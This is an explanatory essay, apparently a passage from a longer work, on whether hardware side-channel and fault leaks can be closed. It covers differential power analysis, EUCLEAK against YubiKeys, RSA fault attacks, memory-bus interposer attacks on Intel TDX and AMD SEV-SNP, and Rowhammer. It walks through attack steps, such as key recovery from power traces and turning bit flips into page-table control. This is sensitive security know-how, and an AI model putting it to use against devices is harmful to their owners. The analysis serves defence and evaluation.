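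CLKSCREW, which Tang, Sethumadhavan and Stolfo published in 2017, showed that an attacker who controlled an Android phone's kernel could push the clock and voltage beyond their safe range and cause errors in TrustZone, an area that Arm's processors keep separate from the kernel. The errors revealed an AES key and made TrustZone accept software without a valid signature. Plundervolt used an undocumented voltage control on Intel processors to recover keys from SGX enclaves. Encrypting the enclave's memory did not prevent this, because the errors happened inside the processor during calculation.

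Intel responded with microcode and firmware updates that lock the voltage control, and a customer can check remotely that the lock is on before trusting an enclave. People who had lowered the voltage to save power or reduce heat lost that option. An attacker can measure timing instead of reading power, but timing can't easily replace control of the voltage, so a working lock removes this route for software.

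### Power management that ignores data

Locking the controls therefore closes the software route to these faults, but hiding sensors only makes power use harder to read. Attackers can still infer it from the clock frequency and other substitutes. TU Graz lists a 2025 paper on power-related attacks through Android's sensor framework. On programmable chips, attackers can build a sensor from circuits that measure tiny delays, and the survey of power attacks describes one such sensor that collected enough data for a standard attack on AES.

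Closing power side channels to software would require that nothing a program can observe depends on how much power the processor uses to handle secret data. Fixing the processor's frequency comes close, but gives up much of its speed. Older Intel chips suggest a way to lose less speed. Sandy Bridge and Ivy Bridge estimated their power consumption instead of measuring it, and on an Ivy Bridge chip Lipp and colleagues could tell instructions apart but not the data they handled. Constant-time code already treats its sequence of instructions as public, so a frequency based only on such an estimate would reveal nothing new about a key.

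The estimate would have to assume the most power-hungry data, or the chip could exceed its limits, and this safety margin would make the chip somewhat slower. Normal use would also have to stay below the emergency limits that react to the real current. A manufacturer could test the approach by selling a processor that works this way and publishing how much speed it loses. Outside teams would run the same code with different secrets, under the heaviest loads they could create, and look for any difference in frequency or running time. If they found none and the processor lost only a few per cent of its speed, the claim that the channel can be closed would hold for software that reads power. If the loss was closer to that from switching off boost, few buyers would accept it, and the rest would be relying on noise and frequent key changes.

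## Smartcards and secure elements as a test of containment

Chipmakers can hide a processor's power sensors from software, but they can't stop someone holding a bank card from attaching their own sensors. Smartcards are meant to keep their secrets even then, as are secure elements, the similar chips inside phones, passports and login keys. They have an advantage over large processors because their makers keep them simple. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) describes a "simpler-is-safer" rule that limits these chips to little more than storing and using keys.

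Smartcards also have an unusually long public record of attempts to contain physical leaks. The US government's TEMPEST programme against electromagnetic leaks is older, but it was classified. In June 1998, almost twenty years before Spectre, Kocher (1998) announced that his team had tested many smartcards with power analysis and found all of them vulnerable. Manufacturers have been defending their chips against power analysis since then.

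### 256 guesses for one byte

Kocher, Jaffe and Jun, in *Differential Power Analysis*, published the method in 1999. The attacker puts a small resistor in the chip's power line and records how the current changes during an encryption. Each recording is called a trace. Suitable recording equipment cost less than $400 at the time. The paper attacks an older cipher, DES, but the same method works on AES:

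1. The attacker has the card encrypt many known messages and records a trace for each.
2. Early in the calculation, the card XORs a message byte with a key byte and looks up the result in a public table. The attacker picks one bit of the table's output to study.
3. For each of the 256 possible key bytes, the attacker works out what that bit would have been for every message.
4. For each guess, the attacker sorts the traces into two groups according to the predicted bit, averages each group and subtracts one average from the other.
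5. If the guess is right, the difference has a spike at the moment when the card handled that bit. If it is wrong, both groups are close to random mixtures and the difference is near zero.

In an example with four messages and no noise, the key byte is 1, and the card draws 1,040 microamps when the last bit of the table's output is 1 and 1,000 when it is 0.

| Message byte | Current (microamps) | Predicted bit if the key byte is 1 | Predicted bit if the key byte is 9 |
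|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1,040 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1,040 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

For a guess of 1, the averages are 1,040 and 1,000, a difference of 40. For a guess of 9, both averages are 1,020.

On a real card, Kocher and colleagues measured an effect of about 40 microamps, several times smaller than the random variation around it. If that variation has a standard deviation of 200 microamps, the random error in the difference over m traces is about 2 × 200/√m. This is 13 microamps for 1,000 traces and 4 for 10,000, which is small enough for the spike to stand out clearly.

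Recovering a 16-byte AES key this way takes only 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses, compared with 2¹²⁸ for guessing the whole key at once. The attacker doesn't need to know when the card handles the chosen bit, because the spike appears at that moment. By 1999, Kocher and colleagues had extracted keys from almost 50 products.

### Noise, delays and limits on use

Designers can weaken the signal, for example with shielding, or add noise. As with Kocher's timing attack, ten times as much noise means the attacker needs 100 times as many traces. Random delays that spread the critical moment evenly over ten positions shrink the spike in the average to a tenth of its height, so detecting it also takes 100 times as many traces.

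However, an attacker who recognises a pattern in the traces can realign them and undo the delays. Kocher and colleagues warned that several vulnerable products had passed reviews because the reviewers processed their data naively. They wanted reviewers to be able to switch the delays off during testing. They also noted that weakening the signal generally can't eliminate it, so an attacker with unlimited traces would still succeed.

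A card can instead limit the number of traces. It can count how often it uses a key and stop at a maximum, or replace the key with a scrambled version after every transaction, so that the attacker can't combine traces from different transactions. The designer then has to state how much a single use may leak, and reviewers have to check that the chip stays within that limit. This approach is similar to a leakage contract but came some twenty years earlier. It doesn't suit every key, because a login key, for example, has to keep the same private key for as long as the website stores the matching public one.

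### Splitting a secret into shares

Masking splits each secret into random shares and calculates with the shares separately. To split 0101 into two shares, the card picks a random number and XORs it with the secret:

| Random share | Other share |
|---|---|
| 1100 | 1001 |
| 0011 | 0110 |
| 1111 | 1010 |

Either share alone is equally likely to be any number, whatever the secret is. No single moment in the trace depends on the secret, so the attacker in the previous example would find no spike. They would have to combine the moments when the card handles each share. Kocher and colleagues described this as a high-order attack in 1999.

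An attacker who has to combine noisy readings of several shares is less certain of the secret than of any one share. Suppose the attacker reads a bit of each share correctly with probability (1 + ε)/2, and the errors are independent. With d shares, the XOR of the readings is correct with probability (1 + εᵈ)/2. In this model, the XOR contains all the information the readings give about the secret bit. When ε is small, the attacker needs at least roughly 1.4/ε²ᵈ traces per secret bit.

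| Shares | Traces per bit if each reading is right 51% of the time | Traces per bit if each reading is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,500 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 8.7 million | 3.1 |
| 3 | 22 billion | 5.0 |

Each extra share multiplies the attacker's work by 2,500 in the noisy case but by only about 1.6 in the clear case, so masking needs noise to be effective. Cryptographers have proved similar exponential bounds for more realistic kinds of noise, and these bounds hold for attackers of any ability.

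They also assume that each measurement depends on only one share, which is hard to guarantee in a real circuit. Suppose the card overwrites one share, 1100, with the other, 1001. Power use depends on which bits change, and those are 0101, the secret itself. When signals reach a logic gate at slightly different times, the gate can switch back and forth before it settles, and the number of these extra switches, called glitches, can depend on both shares. Neighbouring wires can also affect each other's current, which is called coupling. In all these cases, a single measurement depends on both shares, so the attacker no longer has to combine two noisy readings.

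Post-quantum cryptography gives designers more chances to make such mistakes. A program can split one of Kyber's secret numbers into two shares that add up to it, wrapping round at 3,329. It can add and subtract the shares separately, but it can't round them separately. For example, Kyber rounds 1,600 to the bit 1, but if the shares are 800 and 800, each rounds to 0, and combining those bits gives 0. The program therefore needs a longer calculation that rounds correctly without bringing the shares together. Kyber also uses hash functions that work on individual bits and need XOR shares, so the program has to convert between the two kinds. The masking must cover the second encryption as well, because one of the timing attacks on Kyber exploited a leak there.

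### Points for time, skill and equipment

Buyers can't check any of this themselves, so they rely on certification. Under Common Criteria, an international scheme, an accredited laboratory attacks the chip and a public body decides whether to certify it. The laboratory scores each attack by how hard it is. *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, sets out the scoring for the European Union. The laboratory gives separate points for working out an attack and for repeating it on another chip with written instructions, then adds them up. A chip counts as resistant to attackers with "high" potential, the top category, if successful attacks score at least 31 points. The European Commission had not yet adopted this version when ENISA published it, but slides by the industry body GlobalPlatform (2026) give the same thresholds.

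Thiebeauld (2015) gives the example of extracting an AES key from a secure element by statistical analysis. The table shows his scores next to the range that ENISA allows:

| Factor | Working it out: range | Example | Repeating it: range | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0–6 | 3 (under a month) | 0–10 | 3 (under a day) |
| Skill | 0–7 | 5 (expert) | 0–6 | 2 (proficient) |
| Inside knowledge | 0–9 | 6 (critical) | 0–5 | 0 (public) |
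| Number of chips | 0–3 | 0 (under 10) | 0–6 | 0 (under 10) |
| Equipment | 0–7 | 3 (specialised) | 0–8 | 4 (specialised) |

This adds up to 26 points, so the chip would miss the top category. ENISA also gives up to 9 points if the attacker needs special test chips, and some points for packaging that is hard to remove.

Six of the 26 points are for knowing confidential details of the design. The scheme therefore counts secrecy as resistance, although an attacker who works out the design from measurements doesn't need those details. Laboratories also have limited time. ENISA expects a laboratory to spend about three person-months testing a new chip from scratch at the highest level.

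### EUCLEAK

Roche spent two years, with long breaks, finding a leak in the elliptic-curve code that Infineon supplies with its security chips. His attack using this leak works on the YubiKey 5, a popular hardware key for logging in to websites.

To log in, the YubiKey signs a challenge from the website using ECDSA, a signature method based on elliptic curves. For each signature it picks a random one-time number k, called a nonce, and publishes two numbers, r and s. The private key d satisfies

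d = (ks − h)/r mod N

where h is calculated from the challenge and N is a public constant. Anyone who learns k for a single signature can therefore calculate the private key.

The chip has to find the inverse of k, the number that gives 1 when multiplied by k modulo N. Infineon's code used Euclid's algorithm, a series of divisions. To invert 5 modulo 17, it divides 17 by 5, giving 3 remainder 2, then 5 by 2, giving 2 remainder 1, and then 2 by 1, giving 2 with no remainder. Someone who knows the quotients 3, 2 and 2 can work backwards to 5 and 17. In Infineon's code, the time each division took depended on the numbers involved, and Roche could see this in the chip's electromagnetic signal.

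The code masked k by multiplying it by a random number m before inverting it, so the timing revealed only the product. But m was just 32 bits long, so an attacker who knows the product can find m by trying every possibility. A well-known shortcut reduces the search to about 2¹⁶, or 65,536, steps. If the mask were 256 bits long, like the nonce, the shortcut would take about 2¹²⁸ steps.

Roche could not choose or read the keys inside a YubiKey, so he practised on a cheap programmable smartcard with a similar Infineon chip. The card also let him run the code that checks signatures. That code handles no secrets, so Infineon had left out the mask, and Roche could compare the signal with numbers he knew.

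He then recorded 200 signatures from a YubiKey in about five minutes. Six were easy enough to analyse with the patterns he had learned, and five of those revealed the private key. The analysis took about 24 hours, mostly because he matched patterns by hand, and he estimates that automation would cut it to under an hour. His basic equipment cost about €10,000. He also used a €30,000 oscilloscope, but thinks a cheaper one would have worked.

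The attacker gets a copy of the login key for one account. Every account has its own private key, so each requires a separate recording. The attacker needs to open the YubiKey's case, and Roche did not work out how to close it again without the owner noticing. They may also need the owner's password or PIN. heise online's *Yubikey cloning attack* reports that the flaw received a medium severity score of 4.9. Roche says using an affected key is still safer than using none.

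Infineon developed a patch that makes the mask as long as the nonce. Yubico had already been replacing Infineon's code with its own, but owners can't update a YubiKey's firmware, so keys with versions older than 5.7 remain vulnerable. Roche demonstrated the full attack on the YubiKey and the practice card, and found strong signs of the same leak in two newer Infineon products. He believes the leak affected all Infineon security chips with the company's elliptic-curve code.

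### The Titan key

In *A Side Journey to Titan*, Lomne and Roche (2021) extracted the ECDSA key from a Google Titan Security Key, a login device, by measuring the electromagnetic signal of its NXP chip. According to Roche's later paper, *EUCLEAK*, the attack took about 10 hours with the device and 6 hours of analysis. PortSwigger's *This NXP side-channel attack can clone Google Titan 2FA keys* reports Google's view that the attack did not materially undermine the key's protection against remote attackers.

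The Titan researchers also practised on a similar product that let them control the keys. A manufacturer that sells the same code in an open product and a closed one makes the closed one easier to attack, so ENISA tells laboratories in its scoring rules to consider "sibling products" with weaker restrictions.

### Eighty evaluations by one laboratory

By Roche's count, the vulnerable code went through about 80 evaluations between 2010 and 2024, at the two highest levels of vulnerability testing. If each evaluation had independently had a 5% chance of finding the leak, the chance of all 80 missing it would have been under 2%. With a 1% chance each, it would have been 45%. But the evaluations weren't independent, because the same laboratory, TÜVIT, did all of them and much of the code probably stayed the same from one to the next. The 80 certificates are therefore much weaker evidence of security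 than 80 independent evaluations would be.

EUCLEAK also scores below the 31 points that a successful attack on a chip with the highest rating should require. Roche's figures and ENISA's table give about 13 points for working out the attack (more than a month, an expert and specialised equipment) and about 9 for repeating it, a total of 22. Choosing higher values for skill, the practice card and the analysis time raises the total only to 29. A laboratory might score some factors differently, but the attack was clearly within the range that the evaluations were meant to rule out.

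The code's timing depended on a secret, a flaw Kocher had warned about in 1996, and the mask was too short. Both mistakes have known repairs, so this was more a failure of checking than a sign that physical leaks are endless. It supports, in principle, the claim that these leaks can be closed, but it also shows how badly a known rule can fail in practice, even on simple chips with strict testing.

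Supporters of the cost claim can point out that neither attack spreads by itself. A thief who wants a million accounts would have to obtain a great many devices, whereas the attack on Cloudflare Workers needed only an ordinary customer account. This protection depends on how the system uses its keys. ENISA gives the example of a card that has its own key. If the issuer blocks the card within days of its loss, an attack that takes a week is useless. If every card contains the same master key, breaking one card can be worth a year's work. A spy who wants one particular person's account also needs only one device. A far more capable attacker might have found Infineon's flaw in much less than two years, but would still have needed to get close to the chip.

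Published attacks don't show how often certified chips fail, because teams whose attacks fail have little reason to publish. To measure the failure rate, a certification body could pick chips at random from its list and give each to several teams that had no part in the evaluation. The teams would buy related products on the open market, as Roche did, and have two years rather than three months. The body would publish every result, including failed attacks. If nobody broke any of 30 chips, the true failure rate against such teams would probably be below 10%, and the industry could fairly claim to have contained these leaks against attackers of that strength. If the teams broke a third of them, the certificates would mean little. The sample should include chips with masked post-quantum code, which attackers have had far less time to study than the elliptic-curve code that failed.

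## Whether a machine can keep secrets from whoever holds it

Roche only took measurements from the YubiKey while it ran. Someone who holds a chip can also disturb it so that it computes wrongly, which is called fault injection. A single wrong result can reveal a whole key. Smartcard makers have worried about this since the 1990s. Cloud companies now face a similar problem, because they rent out servers and promise that customers' secrets will be safe even from the company that owns the machines.

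### One wrong signature

Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton (1997) showed in *On the Importance of Checking Cryptographic Protocols for Faults* what a single error can do to RSA. The signer computes s = m^d mod N, where m is the message, d is the private exponent and N is the product of two secret primes, p and q. Anyone can check the signature by using the public exponent e to compute s^e mod N, which should equal m. To save time, most software calculates the signature separately modulo p and modulo q and combines the results.

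Take p = 7 and q = 11, so that N = 77, with e = 7 and m = 2. The half modulo 7 is 2 and the half modulo 11 is 8. The only number below 77 that leaves both remainders is 30, so 30 is the correct signature. Now suppose a fault changes the half modulo 11 from 8 to 9. The combined result is 9, which is still right modulo 7 but wrong modulo 11. This means that 9⁷ − 2 is a multiple of 7 but not of 11, and the attacker can calculate

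gcd(9⁷ − 2, 77) = gcd(4,782,967, 77) = 7

The greatest common divisor is one of the secret primes, and dividing 77 by it gives the other. Computing it is fast even for 2,048-bit numbers, so the attacker never has to factor N. Any error works as long as it affects only one half of the computation.

The original attack compared a faulty signature with a correct one for the same message. In this example, that gives gcd(30 − 9, 77) = 7. Arjen Lenstra pointed out that the faulty signature alone is enough if the attacker knows m. Some signature schemes add random padding that the attacker doesn't know, which blocks the calculation.

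### Glitches, and how chips resist them

Plundervolt had to work through software, but an attacker with the chip on a bench has more options. A voltage glitch cuts the supply for a tiny fraction of a second, which can make the chip store a wrong value or skip an instruction. A pulse from a small coil held over the chip has a similar effect by inducing currents in its wires. A laser can switch a few chosen transistors, but the attacker must first open the package. With each method, the attacker usually repeats the operation many times, adjusting the timing and position until a useful fault occurs. The best target is often the instruction that blocks unsigned software from running.

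An RSA chip can protect itself by checking each signature before releasing it. In the example, the chip would compute 9⁷ mod 77, get 37 instead of 2, and discard the signature. With the usual public exponent, 65,537, the check takes 17 modular multiplications, compared with thousands for signing.

The attacker can then try to glitch the check too. Designers respond by repeating important steps or by running two copies of the logic and comparing them. If a glitch works once in 1,000 attempts and the attacker needs two independent ones in the same run, the odds fall to one in a million. At ten attempts per second, success then takes about 28 hours on average instead of under two minutes, which won't deter a serious attacker. One pulse may also upset both copies if they sit close together. Glitch detectors reset the chip when they sense an abnormal voltage. They help more if the chip also erases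 its keys after a few alarms, though a bad power supply could then destroy an honest owner's keys.

In August 2024 Raspberry Pi tested such defences publicly by offering $10,000 to anyone who could read a secret from the one-time programmable memory of its RP2350, a microcontroller that costs about a dollar. The chip has glitch detectors, random delays and a coprocessor that cross-checks the start-up code. Nobody claimed the prize in the first month, so the company doubled it. In January 2025 it announced four winners and a fifth attack by Hextree, a firm it had hired separately.

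| Attacker | Method | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Aedan Cullen | Voltage glitch on the supply to the one-time memory | Chip misread its settings and reopened debug access |
| Marius Muench | Voltage glitch on the main supply | Chip skipped an instruction and ran unsigned code |
| Kévin Courdesses | Laser pulse | Chip accepted unsigned code |
| Hextree | Electromagnetic pulses | Attackers reached protected memory despite the detectors |
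| IOActive | Ion-beam imaging | Attackers read the stored bits directly, without a fault |

Raspberry Pi repaired several of these flaws in a revised chip in July 2025. The RP2350 has no high-level Common Criteria certificate, so the results don't show how a bank card would have fared. Nobody knows how many teams tried and failed. But the variety of the breaks suggests that listing every fault in advance would be hard, since some attacks, such as photographing the memory, can't be stopped by checks on the program's logic.

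### Renting a computer from someone you don't trust

Confidential computing is an attempt to give cloud customers some of a smartcard's protection on a full-sized server. Intel's SGX protects individual programs in enclaves. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect entire virtual machines, so customers can move existing software into them with few changes. In all three, the processor encrypts the protected memory and limits what the host's operating system or hypervisor can do to it. The processor also signs an attestation report identifying the software that started inside the protected area, which the remote customer checks before sending any secrets.

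In a doctoral thesis on how well these systems work, Wilke (2025) writes that access restrictions keep other software out and memory encryption prevents physical attacks. Attackers began defeating the encryption cheaply in 2025.

The attacks used interposers, small circuit boards that fit between a memory module and its slot and give access to the wires that carry encrypted data. This data reveals information because the encryption is deterministic, meaning that the same data written to the same address under the same key always produces the same ciphertext. Suppose a program writes the digits of a secret one after another to the same address, where 0 encrypts to 9F and 1 to 41. An attacker who records 9F, 41, 41 learns that the last two digits are equal. If the attacker can get the program to write a known digit to that address, they learn which ciphertext stands for that digit. With enough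 known digits, they can build a dictionary and read the secret without the encryption key.

Intel describes WireTap, an attack by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue, as building this kind of dictionary for data with few possible values. A signature's one-time number has far too many possible values for a dictionary, but software often processes it in pieces small enough for one. An attacker who recovers the whole number can compute the signing key from it, as happened with the YubiKey. The keys at risk include those that sign SGX attestation reports.

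WireTap worked on DDR4 memory. A month later, *TEE.fail* extended this kind of attack to the newer DDR5 standard. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the attack extracted cryptographic keys from TDX and SEV-SNP using equipment that cost less than $1,000. Earlier estimates had put such a set-up at around $170,000. The attack succeeded even with AMD's ciphertext hiding, which stops the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory but doesn't stop someone from reading it off the wires. With stolen attestation keys, the team could also run work on a graphics processor outside the protected environment and still pass Nvidia's attestation.

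Battering RAM changes the traffic as well as exposing it. It follows BadRAM, a 2024 attack by the same group, for which Intel and AMD issued software fixes. KU Leuven, where some of the researchers work, says the new attack shows that the underlying hardware is still vulnerable. The interposer passes a check at start-up because, as the researchers explain in a quote in The Hacker News (2025), a switch turns it malicious "later". They say it then redirects protected addresses to places the attacker controls.

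DDR5's new command format blocks that trick, but it kept active attacks out only until September 2026. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes an interposer that makes a memory module discard a write. The interposer causes an error on the command wires and disconnects the wire that would report it, so the old value stays in memory and the processor later reads it as current. On TDX, the researchers discarded writes while trusted firmware was clearing space for a new page table. The table kept entries that the attacker had left there, which gave the attacker's virtual machine access to any physical address.

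| Attack | Memory | Equipment cost | What the interposer does | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | About $50 | Redirects addresses | Read and write access to SGX memory; also compromises SEV-SNP |
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | About $1,000 | Records traffic | SGX attestation keys |
| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Records traffic | Keys from TDX and SEV-SNP |
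| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | Under $200 | Discards writes | Control of a protected TDX virtual machine |

All four also require control of privileged software on the server. A rogue operator already has that control, but a technician who only replaces parts may not.

### The counters that large memories gave up

*Security Highlight* (2025), from the test equipment vendor Keysight, traces both WireTap and Battering RAM to a lack of integrity and freshness protection. Integrity protection lets the processor detect data it never wrote, and freshness protection lets it also detect data it wrote but has since replaced.

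An authentication tag, a short code calculated from the data with a secret key, can be used to detect changes to the data, but not, by itself, to detect whether the data is out of date. Suppose a bank's server writes a balance of 100 with its tag and later replaces them with a balance of 20 and a new tag. If an attacker puts back the old balance and tag, they still match.

To detect old data put back into memory, the processor can keep a counter for every line of memory, increase it at each write, and include it in both the encryption and the tag. Old data then fails the check. The counter also makes equal values encrypt differently each time, which would defeat the dictionaries that WireTap and TEE.fail rely on.

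There are too many counters to fit on the processor, and if they are kept in ordinary memory, an attacker can restore an old counter along with the old data. Processors usually solve this with a tree. They group the counters, protect each group with another counter one level up, and repeat until the last counter fits on the chip. With eight branches at each level and 64-byte lines, 128 megabytes of memory needs 7 levels and a terabyte needs 12. In the worst case, checking one read from a terabyte would take about a dozen more reads, although a cache for the tree would avoid most of them. If the counters and tags are 8 bytes each, together they add a quarter to the memory needed, not counting the upper levels.

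Intel's first version of SGX had such a tree. It protected 128 megabytes on early chips, of which programs could use about 96. The later server version dropped the tree and can protect up to 512 gigabytes per processor. Hardly any customer could have moved a large database into 96 megabytes, so giving up freshness is a large part of why confidential computing became a cloud product. It also left the weakness that DDRop exploits. The designers knew what they were omitting, so I would not call this a blunder, but it's a poor example of an unavoidable leak because Intel had already sold chips with the defence.

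### Declaring the problem out of scope

AMD's response to TEE.fail, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), says that the company plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. This exclusion predates the attack. The notice refers to a table in AMD's technical paper on SEV-SNP, and Keysight says that threat models for confidential computing have always excluded physical attacks.

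All security guarantees have limits, including proofs of noninterference, but a limited one can still be useful. SEV-SNP can protect a customer from an outsider who takes over the hypervisor remotely, or from an administrator who has no physical access to the machine. Memory encryption also hinders a thief who removes a memory module and tries to read it elsewhere.

Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that physical access is exactly what secure enclaves ought to protect against. He is right about the case that matters most to many buyers, who pay for an enclave because they distrust the operator. A guarantee that excludes physical attacks by the operator omits much of what these buyers paid for.

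Attestation makes the exclusion harder to defend, because an attacker can get an attestation key without entering a data centre. They can buy a genuine server, extract its key at home and sign reports for software that has no protection. The guards and cameras that cloud providers can cite in their defence don't stop this attack unless the customer has some other proof of where the machine is.

A vendor may also address an attack outside its threat model when the fix is easy. In December 2025 AMD released firmware against an attack that could run an intruder's code on its security processor. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* says the attack also requires physical access and falls outside the threat model, but that AMD decided to provide mitigations anyway. A firmware update can fix a firmware bug but can't add a tree of counters to a memory controller built without one.

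### Attacks that need no screwdriver

AMD does accept responsibility for attacks by a malicious hypervisor. PowerHooK was one of several in 2026, and they have quite different causes.

StackWarp, which researchers at the CISPA research centre in Germany disclosed in January, exploits the stack engine. This part of the processor tracks the stack pointer, the address of the top of a program's working memory, so that instructions don't have to wait for each update. Theobald (2026) explains in *StackWarp*, an article for CISPA, that rapidly switching the engine on and off leaves the pointer with the wrong value. The hypervisor can do this through an undocumented control bit while it runs a second thread on the victim's core. The victim then reads or writes the wrong place on its stack, even though the attacker never decrypts its memory.

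The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) reports that researchers used the flaw to get past password checks and to recover a 2,048-bit RSA key from a single faulty signature, a kind of attack Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton described almost thirty years earlier. AMD released microcode updates in July and October 2025 and scheduled firmware for some embedded chips for April 2026.

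The Skyfall attack, made public in November 2026, builds on the transient scheduler attacks of 2025, in which AMD processors briefly continue with invalid data. To find data quickly in the innermost cache, the processor uses a short hash of the address to guess which way of the set to read. According to *SKYFALL*, AMD's processors calculate this hash for physical and internal addresses as well as for the virtual addresses that programs use. An attacker can therefore choose a virtual address whose hash matches that of protected data, and the processor briefly reads the protected data by mistake.

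The hypervisor first has to get a secret into the cache. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) describes how the hypervisor does this by making a virtual machine fail to start, which leaves part of the machine's saved state behind without the usual cleanup. The researchers recovered register contents and a disk-encryption key this way. They had modified the victim's kernel to pause while the key was in the registers, though they say a real attacker could reach the same moment by stepping through the victim's code. AMD lists a microcode fix dated 12 August and planned to give server makers the platform firmware in November.

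Mior, disclosed in the same week, requires control of the server's start-up firmware as well as the hypervisor. When SEV-SNP starts, a security processor fills in a table that records who owns each page of memory. The researchers rerouted those writes to a graphics card they controlled. The card returned the expected values when the security processor read them back, so start-up finished normally while part of the real table stayed empty. The hypervisor could then switch on debugging for a protected virtual machine and read or change its memory. This worked in all 1,000 attempts. They also forged attestation reports. AMD's fix for the security processor's firmware is also dated 12 August, and platform firmware is planned for December.

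Some of these cases are stronger evidence about hardware leaks than others. StackWarp and Skyfall come from shortcuts that make the processor faster, and Skyfall exploited gaps in a repair that was about a year old. Mior needs no side channel or physical fault. The hardware followed its routing settings, but the security processor failed to ensure that they led to real memory. Mior belongs with Fabricked, which AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* attributes to a missing lock check, and with the attack in *Staleus* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026), which used a register that the hypervisor should not have been able to change. Designers can close such holes with ordinary access checks, so they don't support the inexhaustibility claim, although they are just as damaging for a customer deciding whether to trust a host.

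### A server with freshness protection

Freshness protection would address the weakness that the four interposers exploit, but it would not have stopped StackWarp or Skyfall, because both happen inside the processor, before the memory controller could check anything. Manufacturers could also put memory inside the processor's package, where the wires are much harder to reach, but that limits how much memory a server can have.

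Testing whether a server can keep secrets from its owner would require a manufacturer to sell one that protects hundreds of gigabytes of memory with counters and an integrity tree, and to state in writing that its threat model includes attacks on the memory wires. Independent teams would buy the machines openly, attach any boards they liked, and spend a year or two trying to extract a key or replay old data. They would also measure how much the protection slows ordinary workloads and how much memory it uses.

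If the teams failed and the slowdown was small enough for cloud providers to switch the protection on by default, the claim that these weaknesses can be closed would hold for the memory bus, and the exclusion of physical attacks would look like a way to save money. If the protection held but few customers would pay for it, the limit would be commercial. An attack that got old data past a correctly built tree would be much more surprising than anything in the table of interposers, and would give reason to doubt that any large server can keep secrets from its owner. Even a perfect result would not rule out attacks with lasers, ion beams or power probes, which attackers have so far used mostly on much smaller chips.

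## Whether memory can be protected from Rowhammer

Unlike attacks that use lasers or interposers, Rowhammer doesn't require physical access to the machine. An ordinary program can use it to cause errors in memory it has no permission to write, just by reading its own data repeatedly. Memory makers have been adding defences for more than a decade, and attackers have got past most of them. The newest defence counts every use of every memory row, which may finally let defenders prove that their protection works.

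### How opening a row disturbs its neighbours

Each memory cell stores its bit as charge in a capacitor, which a transistor connects to a shared wire. To read a row of cells, the memory controller (the part of a processor that manages memory) must first open the row. A voltage on the row's own wire switches on all the transistors in the row, and the charge flows to a row buffer, which detects the bits and writes them back at full strength. The controller then closes the row before opening another in the same bank, a block of rows that share a buffer.

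The rows are so close together that opening one, by switching the voltage on its wire, slightly disturbs the rows beside it. A little charge leaks through transistors that should be off, and stray electrons can reach the neighbouring capacitors. One opening has no noticeable effect, but the losses add up until the next refresh. Researchers call the row that the attacker opens the aggressor and the row that loses charge the victim. Slides from Future of Memory and Storage (2025), an industry conference, define the Rowhammer threshold as the smallest number of openings that flips a bit.

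Opening and closing a row takes about 50 nanoseconds. DDR5 memory refreshes every row at least once every 32 milliseconds, which leaves time to open a row about 640,000 times between refreshes. An attacker has to flush the data from the cache after each read, or the next read will come from the cache instead of the memory chip.

In *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* (2014), Kim, Daly and colleagues needed at least 139,000 row openings to cause an error. *QPRAC* (2025) gives 70,000 as the starting point, probably because it counts the openings of each aggressor row when the attacker uses the rows on both sides of the victim. By 2020, researchers had found phone memory that failed after 4,800 openings of each aggressor row. *Towards Remote Attestation of Microarchitectural Attacks* (2026) attributes the growing vulnerability to the smaller capacitors and tighter spacing that come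 from packing more memory into each chip.

Refreshing more often can't make up for such a fall in the threshold. Opening two aggressor rows 4,800 times each takes about half a millisecond, so a DDR5 chip with that threshold would have to refresh every row more than 60 times as often. A typical DDR5 chip already spends 7% or 8% of its time on refreshes, so this would take almost five times the time available.

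### From one flipped bit to control of a machine

Page tables are the most valuable target, because each entry contains the number of a physical page that a program can reach. Suppose one of the attacker's entries points to page 1,000, which is 1111101000 in binary. If the bit worth 16 flips from 0 to 1, the entry points to page 1,016 instead. The attack goes roughly as follows:

1. The attacker hammers their own memory until they find a cell that flips reliably in a useful position.
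2. They give that page back to the operating system and make it create a great many page tables, for example by mapping the same file again and again. One of the tables lands on the vulnerable page, and others fill much of the rest of memory.
3. They hammer the neighbouring rows again, and the entry changes from page 1,000 to page 1,016.
4. If page 1,016 happens to hold another of the attacker's page tables, they can now edit that table as if it were ordinary data. They can make its entries point to any page in the machine, including the kernel's.

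Seaborn and Dullien of Google took over a Linux laptop in this way in 2015. The operating system had checked every access correctly, but bit flips had changed the table it relied on.

### Target row refresh and its decoys

Memory makers introduced target row refresh (TRR) with DDR4. The chip samples the rows that programs open, identifies those that appear often, and refreshes their neighbours early. It can track only a few rows at once, and manufacturers don't publish how it selects them.

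TRRespass (2020) opened more rows than the tracker could follow, all at the same rate, so the tracker often missed the real aggressors among the decoys. It flipped bits on 13 of 42 DDR4 modules. Blacksmith (2021) opened the aggressors more often than the decoys and flipped bits on all 40 modules tested. Suppose an attacker can open rows 80 times between two refreshes and needs 18 decoys to hide two aggressors. If all 20 rows are opened equally often, each aggressor is opened 4 times. If opening each decoy once is enough to fill the tracker, 62 openings remain, and each aggressor is opened 31 times.

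Half-Double, which Google disclosed in 2021, exploits the refreshes that TRR uses as a defence. The attacker mainly hammers a row two places away from the victim row. TRR responds by refreshing the row in between, but refreshing a row opens it, and those extra openings disturb the victim.

Keeping Target Row Refresh (TRR) designs secret slowed attackers, who had to work out each one, but it left customers with no number they could check. A sampler can always miss a row unless its designers can prove a limit on how often it misses any given row.

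### Error correction

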